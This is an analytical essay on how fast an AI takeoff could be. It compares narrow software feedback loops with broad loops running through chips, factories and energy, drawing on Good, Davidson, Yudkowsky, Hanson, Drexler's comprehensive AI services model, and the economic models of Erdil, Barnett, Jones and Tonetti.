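# Broad Technology Loops and Narrow AI Software Loops as Drivers of AI Takeoff Speed

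## Two feedback loops and the meaning of takeoff speed

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, or in which AI makes economic growth speed up sharply. Researchers' estimates of how long it would last range from days to decades. Much of the disagreement is about how AI would speed up its own progress. This feedback loop could be narrow, with AI improving AI software on existing computers, or broad, with automation improving the whole technology base that AI depends on, including chips, factories, robots and energy.

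The idea of such a loop dates from the early years of computing. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an overview from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, quotes Alan Turing's 1950 remark that a machine might help to make up its own programs. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, gave the argument its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself, those could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

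Good's word "machine" can mean a program or physical equipment. Turing's remark concerned programs, and on that reading the explosion could take place on a computer whose hardware never changes. On the broader reading, "machine" also includes the computer itself, the equipment that etches its chips, and the excavator that digs the foundations of the chip factory. Good's premise also covers only design. A better chip design is of no use for computing until a factory produces the chip, and the argument does not establish that production can keep up with design.

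### Four loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes feedback loops by what the AI improves. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the methods that refine a model after its main training, which produces better AI on the same hardware. The paper's example is a leading AI company where AI does all the research and engineering. The systems find better algorithms, the company uses them to train new systems, and the new systems look for the next improvement.

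In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways of making them. An example is AI taking over the thinking work at Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them), and ASML (which builds the machines that print their circuits). The same number of factories then produces chips that do more calculations per second. AI developers use those chips to train more capable systems, which then work on chip engineering.

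The chip production loop raises the number of chips. Robots mine and transport the raw materials and build and run the factories, and some of the added computing power is used to design better robots. Both hardware loops work even if software does not improve. Training with more computing power produces more capable models, and having more of it after training allows more copies to run at once, much like adding staff to a laboratory.

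In the whole-technology loop, which is wider still, automation improves all the technologies that AI depends on, and each improvement helps the others. If AI designs a cheaper electric motor for robots, the cheaper robots can build solar farms at lower cost. Cheaper electricity then cuts the cost of refining silicon and running data centres, and the additional AI this allows can improve motors, batteries and mining equipment. 80,000 Hours describes two mechanisms that belong to this loop. Robotic workers earn money that pays for more robotic workers, and the inventions of AI researchers make every worker, robot or chip more productive.

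Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the borders between the loops are partly a matter of convenience. Chip technology, for example, includes both new chip designs, which a factory can often start printing without delay, and basic materials science, which may take a very long time to reach a finished chip. The chip technology loop falls between narrow and broad because its labour is intellectual but its results have to pass through a factory.

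### Effective compute, cycle time and returns to research

Comparing a cleverer algorithm with a new factory requires a common unit. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, uses effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it:

effective compute = software × physical compute

If one calculation with 2025 software does as much for training as ten calculations did with 2020 software, then software has raised effective compute tenfold on the same hardware. Effective compute for the world's largest training run is software efficiency times calculations per dollar times dollars spent, so a tenfold gain in any of the three raises it tenfold. The software loop raises software efficiency, the chip technology loop raises calculations per dollar, and the chip production loop supplies the hardware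 that the dollars buy. Davidson and colleagues estimate that effective compute has recently grown about 4.2-fold a year from physical compute and threefold from algorithms.

In using this unit, Davidson assumes that some very large amount of computing power would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, so better software only reduces the amount needed. The unit could not measure an insight that allowed something no amount of computing power could have achieved with the older ideas.

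Cycle time is how long it takes for an improvement to start helping to produce the next one. For software, Davidson and colleagues consider the main delay to be training a new leading model, at about three months, though refining a finished model takes much less time. New chip technology has to be introduced in existing factories, which then have to produce enough chips to make a difference. At recent growth rates, producing as many AI chips as already exist takes around a year, while building a new chip factory takes years. These delays reflect today's technology, and more capable AI might shorten them.

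Returns to research, usually written r, are the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Suppose AI does all the research in a software loop, the hardware is fixed, and doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that can run. If r is exactly 1, each doubling of cumulative research takes as long as the one before, and progress is exponential. If r is 2 and one doubling takes twelve months, the next two take six and three. If r is one half, successive doublings take twelve, seventeen and twenty-four months, and progress slows. Even then, progress can jump at the start, because switching from human researchers to a far larger number of AI researchers gives a one-time speedup whatever the value of r.

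In chip production, twice as many robots with twice as many tools can build about twice as much, so r is near 1 even without new inventions. Scarce minerals lower r, and better robot designs raise it.

A sudden takeoff needs a feedback loop with both high returns and short cycles, and a loop can have one without the other. Construction time slows a loop that builds factories, even if its returns are excellent. A software loop that repeats every few weeks may gain less from each round until progress stops.

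### What "fast" and "slow" refer to

Writers use "takeoff speed" to mean several different quantities. The oldest measure is based on the capability of the AI itself. In a 2014 book on superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how long it would take to get from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. According to the research group AI Impacts, his scheme defines a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Davidson and colleagues now think a fast takeoff in this sense is very unlikely, because computing power is limited and training a new model takes months. Much of the current dispute is therefore about takeoffs that Bostrom would call moderate.

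Davidson measures capability by the share of the world's cognitive work that AI could readily take over, and asks how many years AI would take to go from 20% to 100%. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the switch within a year if they prioritised it. Because they may not, Davidson warns that AI capabilities could grow explosively with little or much-delayed effect on economic output.

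In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed based on economic growth. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. The word "slow" is misleading, since output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI should come earlier and should already be worth a great deal.

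The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects that expectation. In a written exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he argues that growth could stay near 5% a year until an abrupt catastrophe. One reason is that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval and distribution still take months. AI capability might then climb steeply for years while the growth rate stayed flat, and Christiano's test would detect the takeoff only at its end. Output is easy to observe, but it depends on adoption and regulation as well as technology.

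Conversely, the economy might grow at unprecedented rates without superintelligence if AI stopped improving at about the human level but robots could build more robots. 80,000 Hours cites economic modelling by the research group Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing under $10,000 each lead to growth of 30% a year.

Takeoff speed can also be measured by progress in physical technology, which lies between capability and output. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI does all their intellectual work. On the fast view, automating AI research sets off a software loop that runs for months while physical technology barely changes, and then the resulting AI produces centuries' worth of inventions in months or less. On the slow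 view, progress also accelerates, but only after everything that goes into making AI has been physically automated, so the acceleration builds up over years and is visible along the way. Unlike the other yardsticks, Cotra's comparison ties each speed to a loop.

Takeoffs could also differ in how many projects take part. One company might pull far ahead of the rest of the world, or hundreds might advance together by buying, copying and licensing each other's work. Speed alone does not determine which happens, although people often assume that a fast takeoff would involve only one project. A software loop could run in several companies at once, and a single country could in principle own most of a broad industrial loop.

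### The debate of 2008

The original disagreement was about the number of projects. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky argued over it in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson started from the observation that people use some tools to improve others. These improvements can form a cycle in which tool A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. When such cycles are short and each tool helps the next a lot, the whole set can improve in a burst. Hanson counted at most three such bursts in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He then imagined a firm, UberTool, that keeps a set of mutually improving tools to itself until it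 can take over most industries, and asked what would persuade an investor to believe the plan.

The closest real case Hanson could find was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help build better tools. In 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this head start, the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at making tools. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. One example cannot settle what a very different kind of toolmaker would do, but it does show that recognizing the feedback loop clearly and early is not enough to exploit it.

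Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop had never really closed, because better software did not change the programmers' brains. Yudkowsky argued that the same was true of nearly all of history. Natural selection produced cats, but the cats did not redesign natural selection, and scientists produced science without rebuilding the human brain. An AI that could rewrite its own design would remove this fixed part. Below some threshold of ability it would achieve nothing, like a chimpanzee told to improve its own brain, but above the threshold each gain would make the next one larger. Yudkowsky answered the objection that each further step might need exponentially more effort by pointing out that evolution, under roughly constant pressure, had not needed exponentially more time for each step towards the human brain. Yudkowsky granted that such analogies support qualitative predictions at best.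 The argument also requires a value of r for AI research, which the analogies do not provide.

After reading Bostrom's book, Hanson returned to the subject on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks through many separate mental modules, so there is no single place to improve it. Someone in the year 1000 who had heard that "industry" was coming might have pictured a blacksmith forging it alone, when in fact it took thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Hanson also held that most software innovation follows from cheaper hardware. He thought software might rival human abilities "in centuries", which now looks too slow. 80,000 Hours reports that GPT-5, a single general-purpose model, answers known scientific questions better than people with PhDs and reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. This evidence also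 counts against the view that engineers must build abilities one module at a time, but it does not answer Hanson's question of how one project could out-innovate everyone else, or refute his claim about hardware.

The 2008 argument was about concentration, and Hanson never denied that smarter machines could raise growth everywhere. The argument mixed two kinds of breadth: how many people and firms contribute to progress, and how many technologies have to improve. Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff a decade later, though Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Eric Drexler's comprehensive AI services model, which describes advanced AI as a growing set of task-focused services, also spreads improvement over many systems.

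The breadth that matters for takeoff speed is the number of technologies the feedback loop depends on. If AI progress soon requires better chips, more factories and more power, the loop can go no faster than the slowest of those steps, however good the software is. If AI can find enough improvements on the hardware it already has, software can advance far while the factories change little.

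## What Drexler's comprehensive AI services model says about recursive improvement

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, developed the comprehensive AI services (CAIS) model as an alternative to the usual assumption that an intelligence explosion would happen inside a single agent that acts in the world and rewrites itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) agrees with Good that an intelligence explosion is possible. But he expects the improvement to come from ordinary research and development, in which AI does more and more of the work.

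The loop in Drexler's 2019 report consists mostly of software, though his phrase "recursive technology improvement" could be misread as meaning the whole-technology loop. That broader loop comes from his later essays.

### From separate tasks to a feedback loop

Drexler describes AI research as a collection of technical tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems), searching for better network architectures, and designing chips. These tasks are loosely coupled, so someone who designs an architecture can benefit from a good benchmark without knowing how to build one, and no task requires a worker who can do everything.

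If advances in AI can automate or speed up any human task, they can also automate or speed up the AI research tasks that people still do, one after another, until few or none remain.

This process had begun before the report came out. By 2017, researchers were using automated search to choose training settings. They also used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, to find better network components and rules for adjusting a network during training. In a talk with the same title as the later report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) pointed out that such systems already outperformed human designers in one core area, though this was not revolutionising the world.

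People still had to define what each search should cover, and Drexler expected fundamental new ideas to depend on human insight for some time. But with tools that build and test ideas quickly, researchers can turn each insight into a working system sooner. Partial automation therefore speeds up AI research, including research on further automation.

The loop closes because AI research produces tools for further AI research. A faster training method, for example, lets researchers run more architecture searches, and one of these finds a better network that improves a program for writing research code. As machines take over more research tasks, less of the work has to wait for people. Drexler concludes that AI development could reach a pace that "has no obvious limits".

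Drexler presents the model as fully generic, with no assumptions about how fast or in what order automation proceeds, so it implies no particular cycle time and no value for r, the returns to research. The argument above would still hold if r were below 1 and progress slowed after an initial jump.

In this model, AI research tools produce new tools that replace the old ones, so the system as a whole improves without any component having to modify itself. Drexler gives two reasons to expect this process to come before a self-rewriting agent. First, putting all of AI research inside one agent does not simplify the research, and it adds the requirements that the parts fit tightly together and that the agent act on its own. Second, an AI that could redesign itself would already have to be good at AI development, and its developers could immediately use that skill in ordinary research.

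The second reason also bears on Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that an AI below some threshold of ability would achieve nothing by trying to improve itself. A system far too weak to redesign itself can still help human researchers, as the automated searches of 2017 did. Research can therefore start to accelerate well below Yudkowsky's threshold, although this does not rule out a sharper acceleration above it.

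Drexler also argues that human oversight need not slow the loop. He distinguishes doing some of the research (participation) from setting objectives and judging results (guidance) and watching for danger (monitoring). Participation can cause delays, but guidance and monitoring can take place outside the loop, so the research could run at machine speed while people still oversaw it. This works only if people can assess the results about as fast as the loop produces them, or are willing to stop it when they cannot.

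### What is inside the 2019 loop

Drexler's wording gives some support to the broad reading. In slides summarising the model, Drexler (2019) says that AI research automation leads to "recursive technology improvement", which in turn leads to comprehensive AI services. "Technology" could include motors, mines and power stations.

In discussing human oversight, Drexler separates basic AI technology, such as algorithms, training methods, machine-learning components and research tools, from applications that act on the world. The loop produces basic technology, and researchers use it to produce the next round. Applications use this technology but are not part of the loop. An AI service for hospitals may need years of testing with doctors and patients, but researchers can develop the next training algorithm without waiting for that testing to finish.

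Drexler makes this distinction for safety reasons, since the risks that concern him come mostly from applications. The distinction also matters for takeoff speed, because much of the slow work falls outside the loop.

The 2018 talk has the same structure. Drexler describes an "AI technology base" that advances "at AI speed", and he mentions that powerful AI would hugely expand productive capacity. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah also understood the loop this way. His summary on the forum LessWrong, again titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes research services that improve the "basic AI building blocks", which then improve the research services.

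Drexler includes chip design among the tasks of AI research, which complicates this reading. His examples of basic technology do not mention chips, but they are only examples, so chips could still count. Even so, AI would automate only the design work here, so the model includes the design part of the chip technology loop but not manufacturing.

Two other passages suggest that Drexler was not thinking of a loop that has to build its own hardware. He describes basic research as using "allocated machine resources", which implies that computing power is supplied from outside the loop. He also sees substantial reason to think that affordable, widely available hardware could already run superintelligent-level AI at more than human speed. If so, the loop would not need new factories to run the systems it invents, though it might still need them for the experiments and training runs that lead to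 those systems.

The loop Drexler described in 2019 is therefore closest to the software loop, and no part of it has to be slow. Drexler himself warned that AI capabilities might advance surprisingly rapidly. A series of small improvements can be very fast if each one takes only days, although CAIS can sound gradual because it has no single moment when a machine starts to rewrite itself. The model implies a slow takeoff only with a further premise, such as diminishing returns to research or a need for more hardware.

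### Implementation capacity and the broad loop

The broad loop appears in a series of essays that Drexler began several years after the report. In *The Platform*, he introduces the term "implementation capacity" for the ability to turn goals into working systems at scale. He divides the work into five stages, all of which AI can eventually accelerate: design, development, production, deployment and adaptation. He adds that production systems are also products of this workflow. For example, a factory's equipment had to go through the same five stages before it could make anything.

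One example, which is not Drexler's, is a new machine for printing circuits on silicon wafers, the discs that factories cut into chips. Design starts with a specification, such as how fine the lines must be and how many wafers the machine must print per hour. AI can propose thousands of layouts and simulate their optics, heat and vibration. Almost all of this work happens on computers. It requires a physical experiment only when the simulation needs a measurement nobody has made, such as how a new coating behaves under intense light.

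During development, engineers build and test prototypes. AI can plan the tests, interpret the measurements and redesign a faulty part within minutes. Then someone has to make the new part, fit it, and print more wafers to test it. Each round of improvement includes a wait for this physical work, although better simulation can reduce the number of rounds.

Physical work limits the speed of almost every step of production, because suppliers have to cut metal, polish mirrors and assemble thousands of components. Drexler expects AI to help by designing specialised production machines that are faster and cheaper than robots. He mentions an existing type of assembly machine that can make more than 300 million units a year, but only of a single product. Such machines suit goods that sell in huge numbers, whereas chip-printing machines sell in far smaller numbers, and any special equipment for making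 them would first have to go through the five stages.

Deployment means shipping the machine to a chip factory, then assembling, connecting and calibrating it there. AI can direct the work and make the machine easier to operate, but shipping and installation are physical. Adaptation means printing wafers, checking them for defects and making corrections. A software correction can take effect at once, but the evidence for it comes from wafers the factory has already processed. If a correction needs a new part, the engineers have to return to the design stage.

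All this must happen before the machine produces chips that can run more AI, so each turn of the loop involves manufacturing first the machine and then the chips. Faster thinking shortens the turn only up to a point. Suppose that thinking takes two thirds of the time and physical work takes the rest. If AI made the thinking instantaneous and changed nothing else, the turn would be three times as fast. Further intelligence would then help only if it reduced the physical work.

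The essay describes the workflow, and Drexler's later overview of the series, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, turns it into the whole-technology feedback loop. The overview defines transformative AI as "implementation capacity applied to expanding implementation capacity, including AI".

In *The Platform*, Drexler expects new systems to spread slowly at first and then more rapidly as AI becomes stronger and more general. He does not conclude that physical production would keep this loop slow. Drexler (2025), in *The Bypass Principle*, argues that AI applications will often bypass obstacles instead of overcoming them. The later overview's examples include replacing a whole process instead of repairing its parts and avoiding inflexible organisations altogether. These are good ways to avoid bureaucratic delay, but they are less convincing for physical delays such as the time it takes to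 polish the mirrors used to print circuits, unless AI finds a way to print circuits without them.

In the longer term, Drexler believes that manufacturing with atomic precision could transform production as deeply as digital circuits transformed computing. He acknowledges that most people do not find this credible, but cites a 2006 committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, which he says endorsed the physical principles and called for a research programme. Even if the principles are sound, they do not determine how long it would take to build the first such factory with today's tools. A forecast of a fast broad loop that relies on this technology has to include that time.

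Drexler's examples of AI improving AI are mostly software. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* begins with automatic differentiation, which calculates how each part of a neural network should change during training. Researchers previously had to derive these calculations by hand for each family of models. Drexler also mentions search methods that often make choosing training settings about ten times more efficient. He argues that removing one such bottleneck brings only a small gain, while removing all of them would bring a revolution. In a note, he says that faster research also lays the foundations for a similar acceleration in physical systems.

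In *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, Drexler also anticipates that AI will cut the work of connecting different models from months to days. Neither essay gives a reason to think that this software work must wait for faster factories. Together, Drexler's writings describe a fast software loop and a wider industrial loop, and the software loop could start to accelerate first.

### Two kinds of breadth

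CAIS is certainly broad in its organisation, since many services contribute to progress instead of one agent. Whether the loop includes physical technology is a separate question. The two can combine in four ways:

| | Software only | Hardware too |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent** | An AI rewrites its own code on the computers it already has | One AI also runs the mines, chip factories and power stations that supply it |
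| **Many services** | Research tools improve one another on existing computers | Many services design, build and run the industries that supply them |

Yudkowsky's self-rewriting AI of 2008 starts as a single agent improving its own software. The loop in Drexler's 2019 report is also mainly in software, but it runs across many services, and his later idea of implementation capacity extends to technology more broadly. The debate about takeoff often confuses the number of systems involved with whether they can improve through software alone. AI companies' use of hundreds of specialised tools doesn't show that takeoff will be gradual, because those tools can improve one another quickly if they need only computing time. A single agent, however capable, would still have to wait for construction if it needed a new chip factory.

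Drexler treats how centralised organisations are, how integrated their tools are and how tasks are structured as distinct and only loosely connected questions. He accepts that rapid progress with private tools could open wide gaps between competitors and concentrate the strongest capabilities in one leader. A single company might then own all the services, much like Hanson's imagined firm UberTool.

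### The challenge from foundation models

Foundation models, which came to dominate AI after 2019, fit poorly with the picture of many separate services. A foundation model is a large model that developers train once, at great expense, on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. In the report, Drexler argued that the growing diversity of AI technologies was evidence against one general-purpose system ever containing a world-class research process. Today a single language model can write code, use tools and help to train other models, abilities that Drexler now emphasises.

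This matters for takeoff speed because a shared model can turn gradual, task-by-task automation into a jump. Suppose a laboratory wants to automate fifty research tasks. If each task needs its own system at $10 million, the laboratory can automate them one at a time, for a total of $500 million. If it instead needs a shared model that costs $450 million, plus $1 million to adapt it to each task, the total is the same, but the laboratory automates nothing until it has spent the first $450 million. All fifty tasks then become cheap to automate at nearly the same time.

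The jump has been less abrupt than this in practice, because developers have released a series of foundation models, each somewhat more capable than the last. The objection still weakens the 2019 picture of automation advancing steadily from task to task. But the basic loop still applies, because a general model that designs its successor is also a research tool that produces a better one.

Drexler (2025), in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, admits that when he wrote his original report on comprehensive AI services, which came out before GPT-2, he had "no idea" how strong and general language models could become. He maintains that the report's larger picture has survived. He argues that large models will increasingly specialise in the general tasks of interpreting requests, keeping track of context and directing smaller models built for particular fields. One of his examples is Biomni, a Stanford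 system in which a language model coordinates 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. He suggests that RSI, the usual abbreviation for recursive self-improvement, should stand for "recursive systems improvement".

Drexler's economic argument starts from the amount of computation needed to train a model. This grows with the square of the model's size, because a larger model has more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and needs proportionally more data. By this calculation, the budget for one model with 500 billion parameters could train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each. The small models would also be much cheaper to run.

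As Drexler points out, this calculation covers only computation. Specialised models also need suitable data, people who know the field, and a way to work together, although he expects AI to make all of these easier. The calculation also doesn't show that 10,000 small models could replace the large model's reasoning. In Biomni, a general language model still selects which tools to use. This example supports Drexler's view that useful systems have many parts, but also shows that those parts can depend heavily on one general model.

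The organisation of AI can affect the speed of the software loop. Developers can update specialised models separately, and Drexler expects the time needed for each update to fall from months to days. The whole development cycle might shrink to hours when performance is easy to measure and the risks are low. But if progress in AI research comes mainly from new general models, the relevant cycle is the training of a new leading model, which Davidson and colleagues put at about three months. Daily updates to specialised models would speed up a takeoff only to the extent that they make the system better at AI research.

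## The case that broad automation sets the pace

Drexler's software loop and his wider industrial loop both start from research and development (R&D). In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that R&D will account for only a small part of AI's effect. They expect AI to raise growth mainly by doing ordinary work across the economy, which would also speed up technological progress. Heads of AI companies often take the opposite view. OpenAI's Sam Altman, for example, has written that AI's impact on scientific progress is likely to surpass all its other effects.

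Erdil and Barnett concede that a technology that automated all R&D and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth, but they deny that automating R&D would be the most valuable use of AI. They base this on how much research has contributed to growth so far and on what a researcher's job involves.

### How much growth comes from research

Between 1988 and 2022, US labour productivity (output per hour worked) grew by about 1.9% a year. About half of this came from capital deepening (more equipment per worker). Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity (TFP), the growth that remains after counting extra labour and capital. Erdil and Barnett report that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only 0.2 percentage points to privately funded R&D. They attribute another 0.2 points to public R&D, which is a smaller share of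 spending but probably benefits outsiders more, based on a 2023 study by Fieldhouse and Mertens. Research therefore accounted for about 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or roughly 20%. Better management, the spread of existing knowledge and learning by doing explain much of the rest of TFP growth.

The US invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private R&D. This five-to-one ratio matches their contributions to productivity growth, which are about 50% from capital and 10% from R&D.

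Erdil and Barnett then compare research with labour in general. A 1% increase in labour raises US output by about 0.6%, which they think is about five times the effect of a 1% increase in R&D. If these ratios held for larger changes, doubling labour would raise output by about 52% and doubling R&D by about 9%. Even if R&D caused all TFP growth, which some economists assume but Erdil and Barnett consider unsupported, a 1% increase in R&D would raise output by only about 0.3%, half the effect of labour.

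The 20% figure depends partly on how growth accounting assigns credit. When a factory buys a better machine, much of the gain counts as capital deepening, even if the machine exists only because of earlier research. Erdil and Barnett accept that new technology is essential to long-run growth. Their figure is a reasonable estimate of R&D's direct contribution, but it does not measure how much growth would have remained without any research.

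### What a researcher's job involves

If research were mostly abstract reasoning, AI might automate it well before it could replace shop assistants or estate agents. Erdil and Barnett tested this on 14 tasks that O*NET, a US survey of occupations, lists for medical scientists. They judged that AI could do only six of the tasks, and only one of the five most important, by reasoning alone, which they take to include writing, coding and mathematics. Writing journal articles and grant applications qualified, but preparing tissue samples and operating electron microscopes did not. When they had the language model GPT-4.5 classify the tasks of 12 common research occupations, the results were similar.

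To take over a researcher's whole job, AI would have to manage long projects, coordinate with colleagues, operate ordinary software and handle laboratory equipment. Erdil and Barnett argue that a system that could do all this could also do most other jobs, and that somewhat weaker systems would already have taken over many of them. They therefore expect several disruptive waves of job automation before AI transforms science, so the public would see a takeoff coming.

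The evidence is strongest for laboratory science. Medical scientists' work is dominated by physical tasks, such as handling toxic materials and tissue samples. AI researchers do few such tasks because they work mostly on computers. They still have to manage long projects and judge which experiments are worth running, but those abilities alone would not let an AI do physical work such as rewiring a house.

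### Why technology depends on the wider economy

Erdil and Barnett expect most of the acceleration in science and technology to come from automating work outside R&D, even after AI fully takes over R&D. Barnett defended this claim in the forum discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* by distinguishing formal R&D from technological progress, which also needs infrastructure, tools and many kinds of supporting labour.

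Researchers who invent a new type of battery need purified chemicals, test equipment and electricity, all of which other industries supply. Once a factory starts production, its staff discover faults that never appeared in the laboratory and waste less material with each batch. This learning by doing requires actual production. Other firms then have to hear about the battery, buy new equipment and train their staff. If AI automated only the researchers' thinking, all these later steps would continue at their old speed. If AI instead automated the mines, chemical plants and factories, the laboratory would get cheaper materials and better equipment even if its researchers worked as before.

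Broad automation also changes how an economy grows. At present, a country can use its output to build more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine adds less than the last. If AI and robots can do the workers' jobs, the country can expand both. As in the chip production loop, doubling both would roughly double output, and learning by doing at the larger scale would add more. If productivity rises by 10% each time, output grows 2.2-fold instead of twofold, and the next doubling takes about a tenth less time. Erdil and Barnett think these increasing returns could raise growth to ten times today's rate or more. Epoch AI explores this outcome in detail with GATE, its simulation of the whole economy.

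Erdil and Barnett call this process a "general automation explosion". It is a version of the whole-technology loop in which production matters more than invention. They have a commercial interest in the subject. According to *You Better Mechanize*, they founded the startup Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu to develop training data and virtual work environments for automating the entire economy.

### Weak links

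In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti offer a more formal reason why breadth matters. They treat production as a set of tasks that are all necessary, so the tasks that improve slowest, which they call weak links, hold back total output. The idea goes back to the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

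In a simplified form of their model, output depends on the amounts Yᵢ of the individual tasks:

output = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti assume it is below 1. If σ is one half, the formula reduces to 1/output = Σ 1/Yᵢ. Suppose a product requires two tasks and a firm can do 4 units of each per day. Output is then 2. If AI raises the first task to 100 units, output rises to about 3.8. Even an infinite amount of the first task would raise it only to 4.

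The same reasoning gives a formula for the gain from making part of the economy infinitely productive while leaving the rest unchanged. If that part accounts for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Jones and Tonetti apply this in a later draft to software, which is about 2% of US GDP, and to cognitive labour, which they assume is a third:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | GDP gain from infinite software | GDP gain from infinite cognitive labour |
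|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

At σ = 1 the gain would be infinite in both columns, so the result depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti cite surveys of the economic literature in which the typical estimate of σ for capital and labour is around 0.5. They also note that the number of transistors on a chip has grown about 50-million-fold since the 1970s, while the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%. This is expected if σ is below 1, because people who already have plenty of computing power gain little from more of it. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that although a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

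These calculations leave out the possibility that AI might invent better machines for the remaining tasks, but the full model includes it. In that model, firms use a machine for a task once the machine becomes cheaper than a person. The economy spends part of its output on research, which improves machines and leads firms to automate more tasks. This raises output, which pays for further research.

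To set their model's parameters, Jones and Tonetti estimated that machines did about 33% of tasks in the US in 1950 and 81% in 2023, and that machines improve at any given task at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. They calculated that if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in TFP since then would have disappeared. Most of the gain therefore came from using machines for more kinds of work. This is the most direct historical evidence for the importance of breadth.

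That evidence depends on ChatGPT's estimates of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked it to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each had been automated in different years, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half the estimated rate, the minimum advantage of machines over people in the private business sector falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

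In the January 2026 draft, the simulated economy accelerates so slowly that output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19% higher in 2060. In the March draft, which lowers σ from 0.5 to 0.3, output is 13% higher in 2060. Annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075.

### Why the two pairs disagree about speed

Both pairs think broad automation sets the pace, but Erdil and Barnett expect it to bring very fast growth eventually, while Jones and Tonetti's main forecast is a slow acceleration. Weak links do not explain this difference, because Erdil and Barnett also use the idea when they argue that AI researchers with a fixed stock of hardware would soon run short of computing power for experiments.

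In the March draft's second scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. σ stays at 0.3, but growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. (Real resources are finite, so infinite income means the model has broken down.) The model can therefore produce either slow or fast acceleration with equally weak links.

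Jones and Tonetti summarise the difference in a quantity Φ, which has much the same role as r, the returns to research, in a software loop. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. They approximate it as:

Φ ≈ (growth in human productivity + automation rate ÷ (1−σ)) ÷ initial growth rate

The automation rate is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If human productivity grows at 0.5%, the initial growth rate is 3% and the automation rate is 1.7%, Φ is about 1. If the automation rate is 4% instead, Φ is about 2. At a constant 1.7% a year, machines would need about forty years to take over half of the tasks that people still do.

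Jones and Tonetti differ from Erdil and Barnett in how soon they assume machines can take over the remaining human work. Jones and Tonetti base their main forecast on the past rate of automation, and they expect people to keep some tasks, such as running a kindergarten or looking after a confused patient at night, for at least several decades. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to outperform people at nearly all economically valuable work, though only after several years or decades of increasingly disruptive automation. In Jones and Tonetti's main scenario, incomes follow almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3% of them forever.

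Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts robots capable of general human labour by around the end of this decade and growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk show growth reaching 13% in the fast scenario, which the post dates to 2040. Bayesian Investor still expects weak links after 2030, but thinks they will mostly be limits such as energy supply rather than human labour. Conversable Economist adds land, natural resources and the slow pace of organisational and political change. Limits like these could slow Erdil and Barnett's fast growth even if no job required a person.

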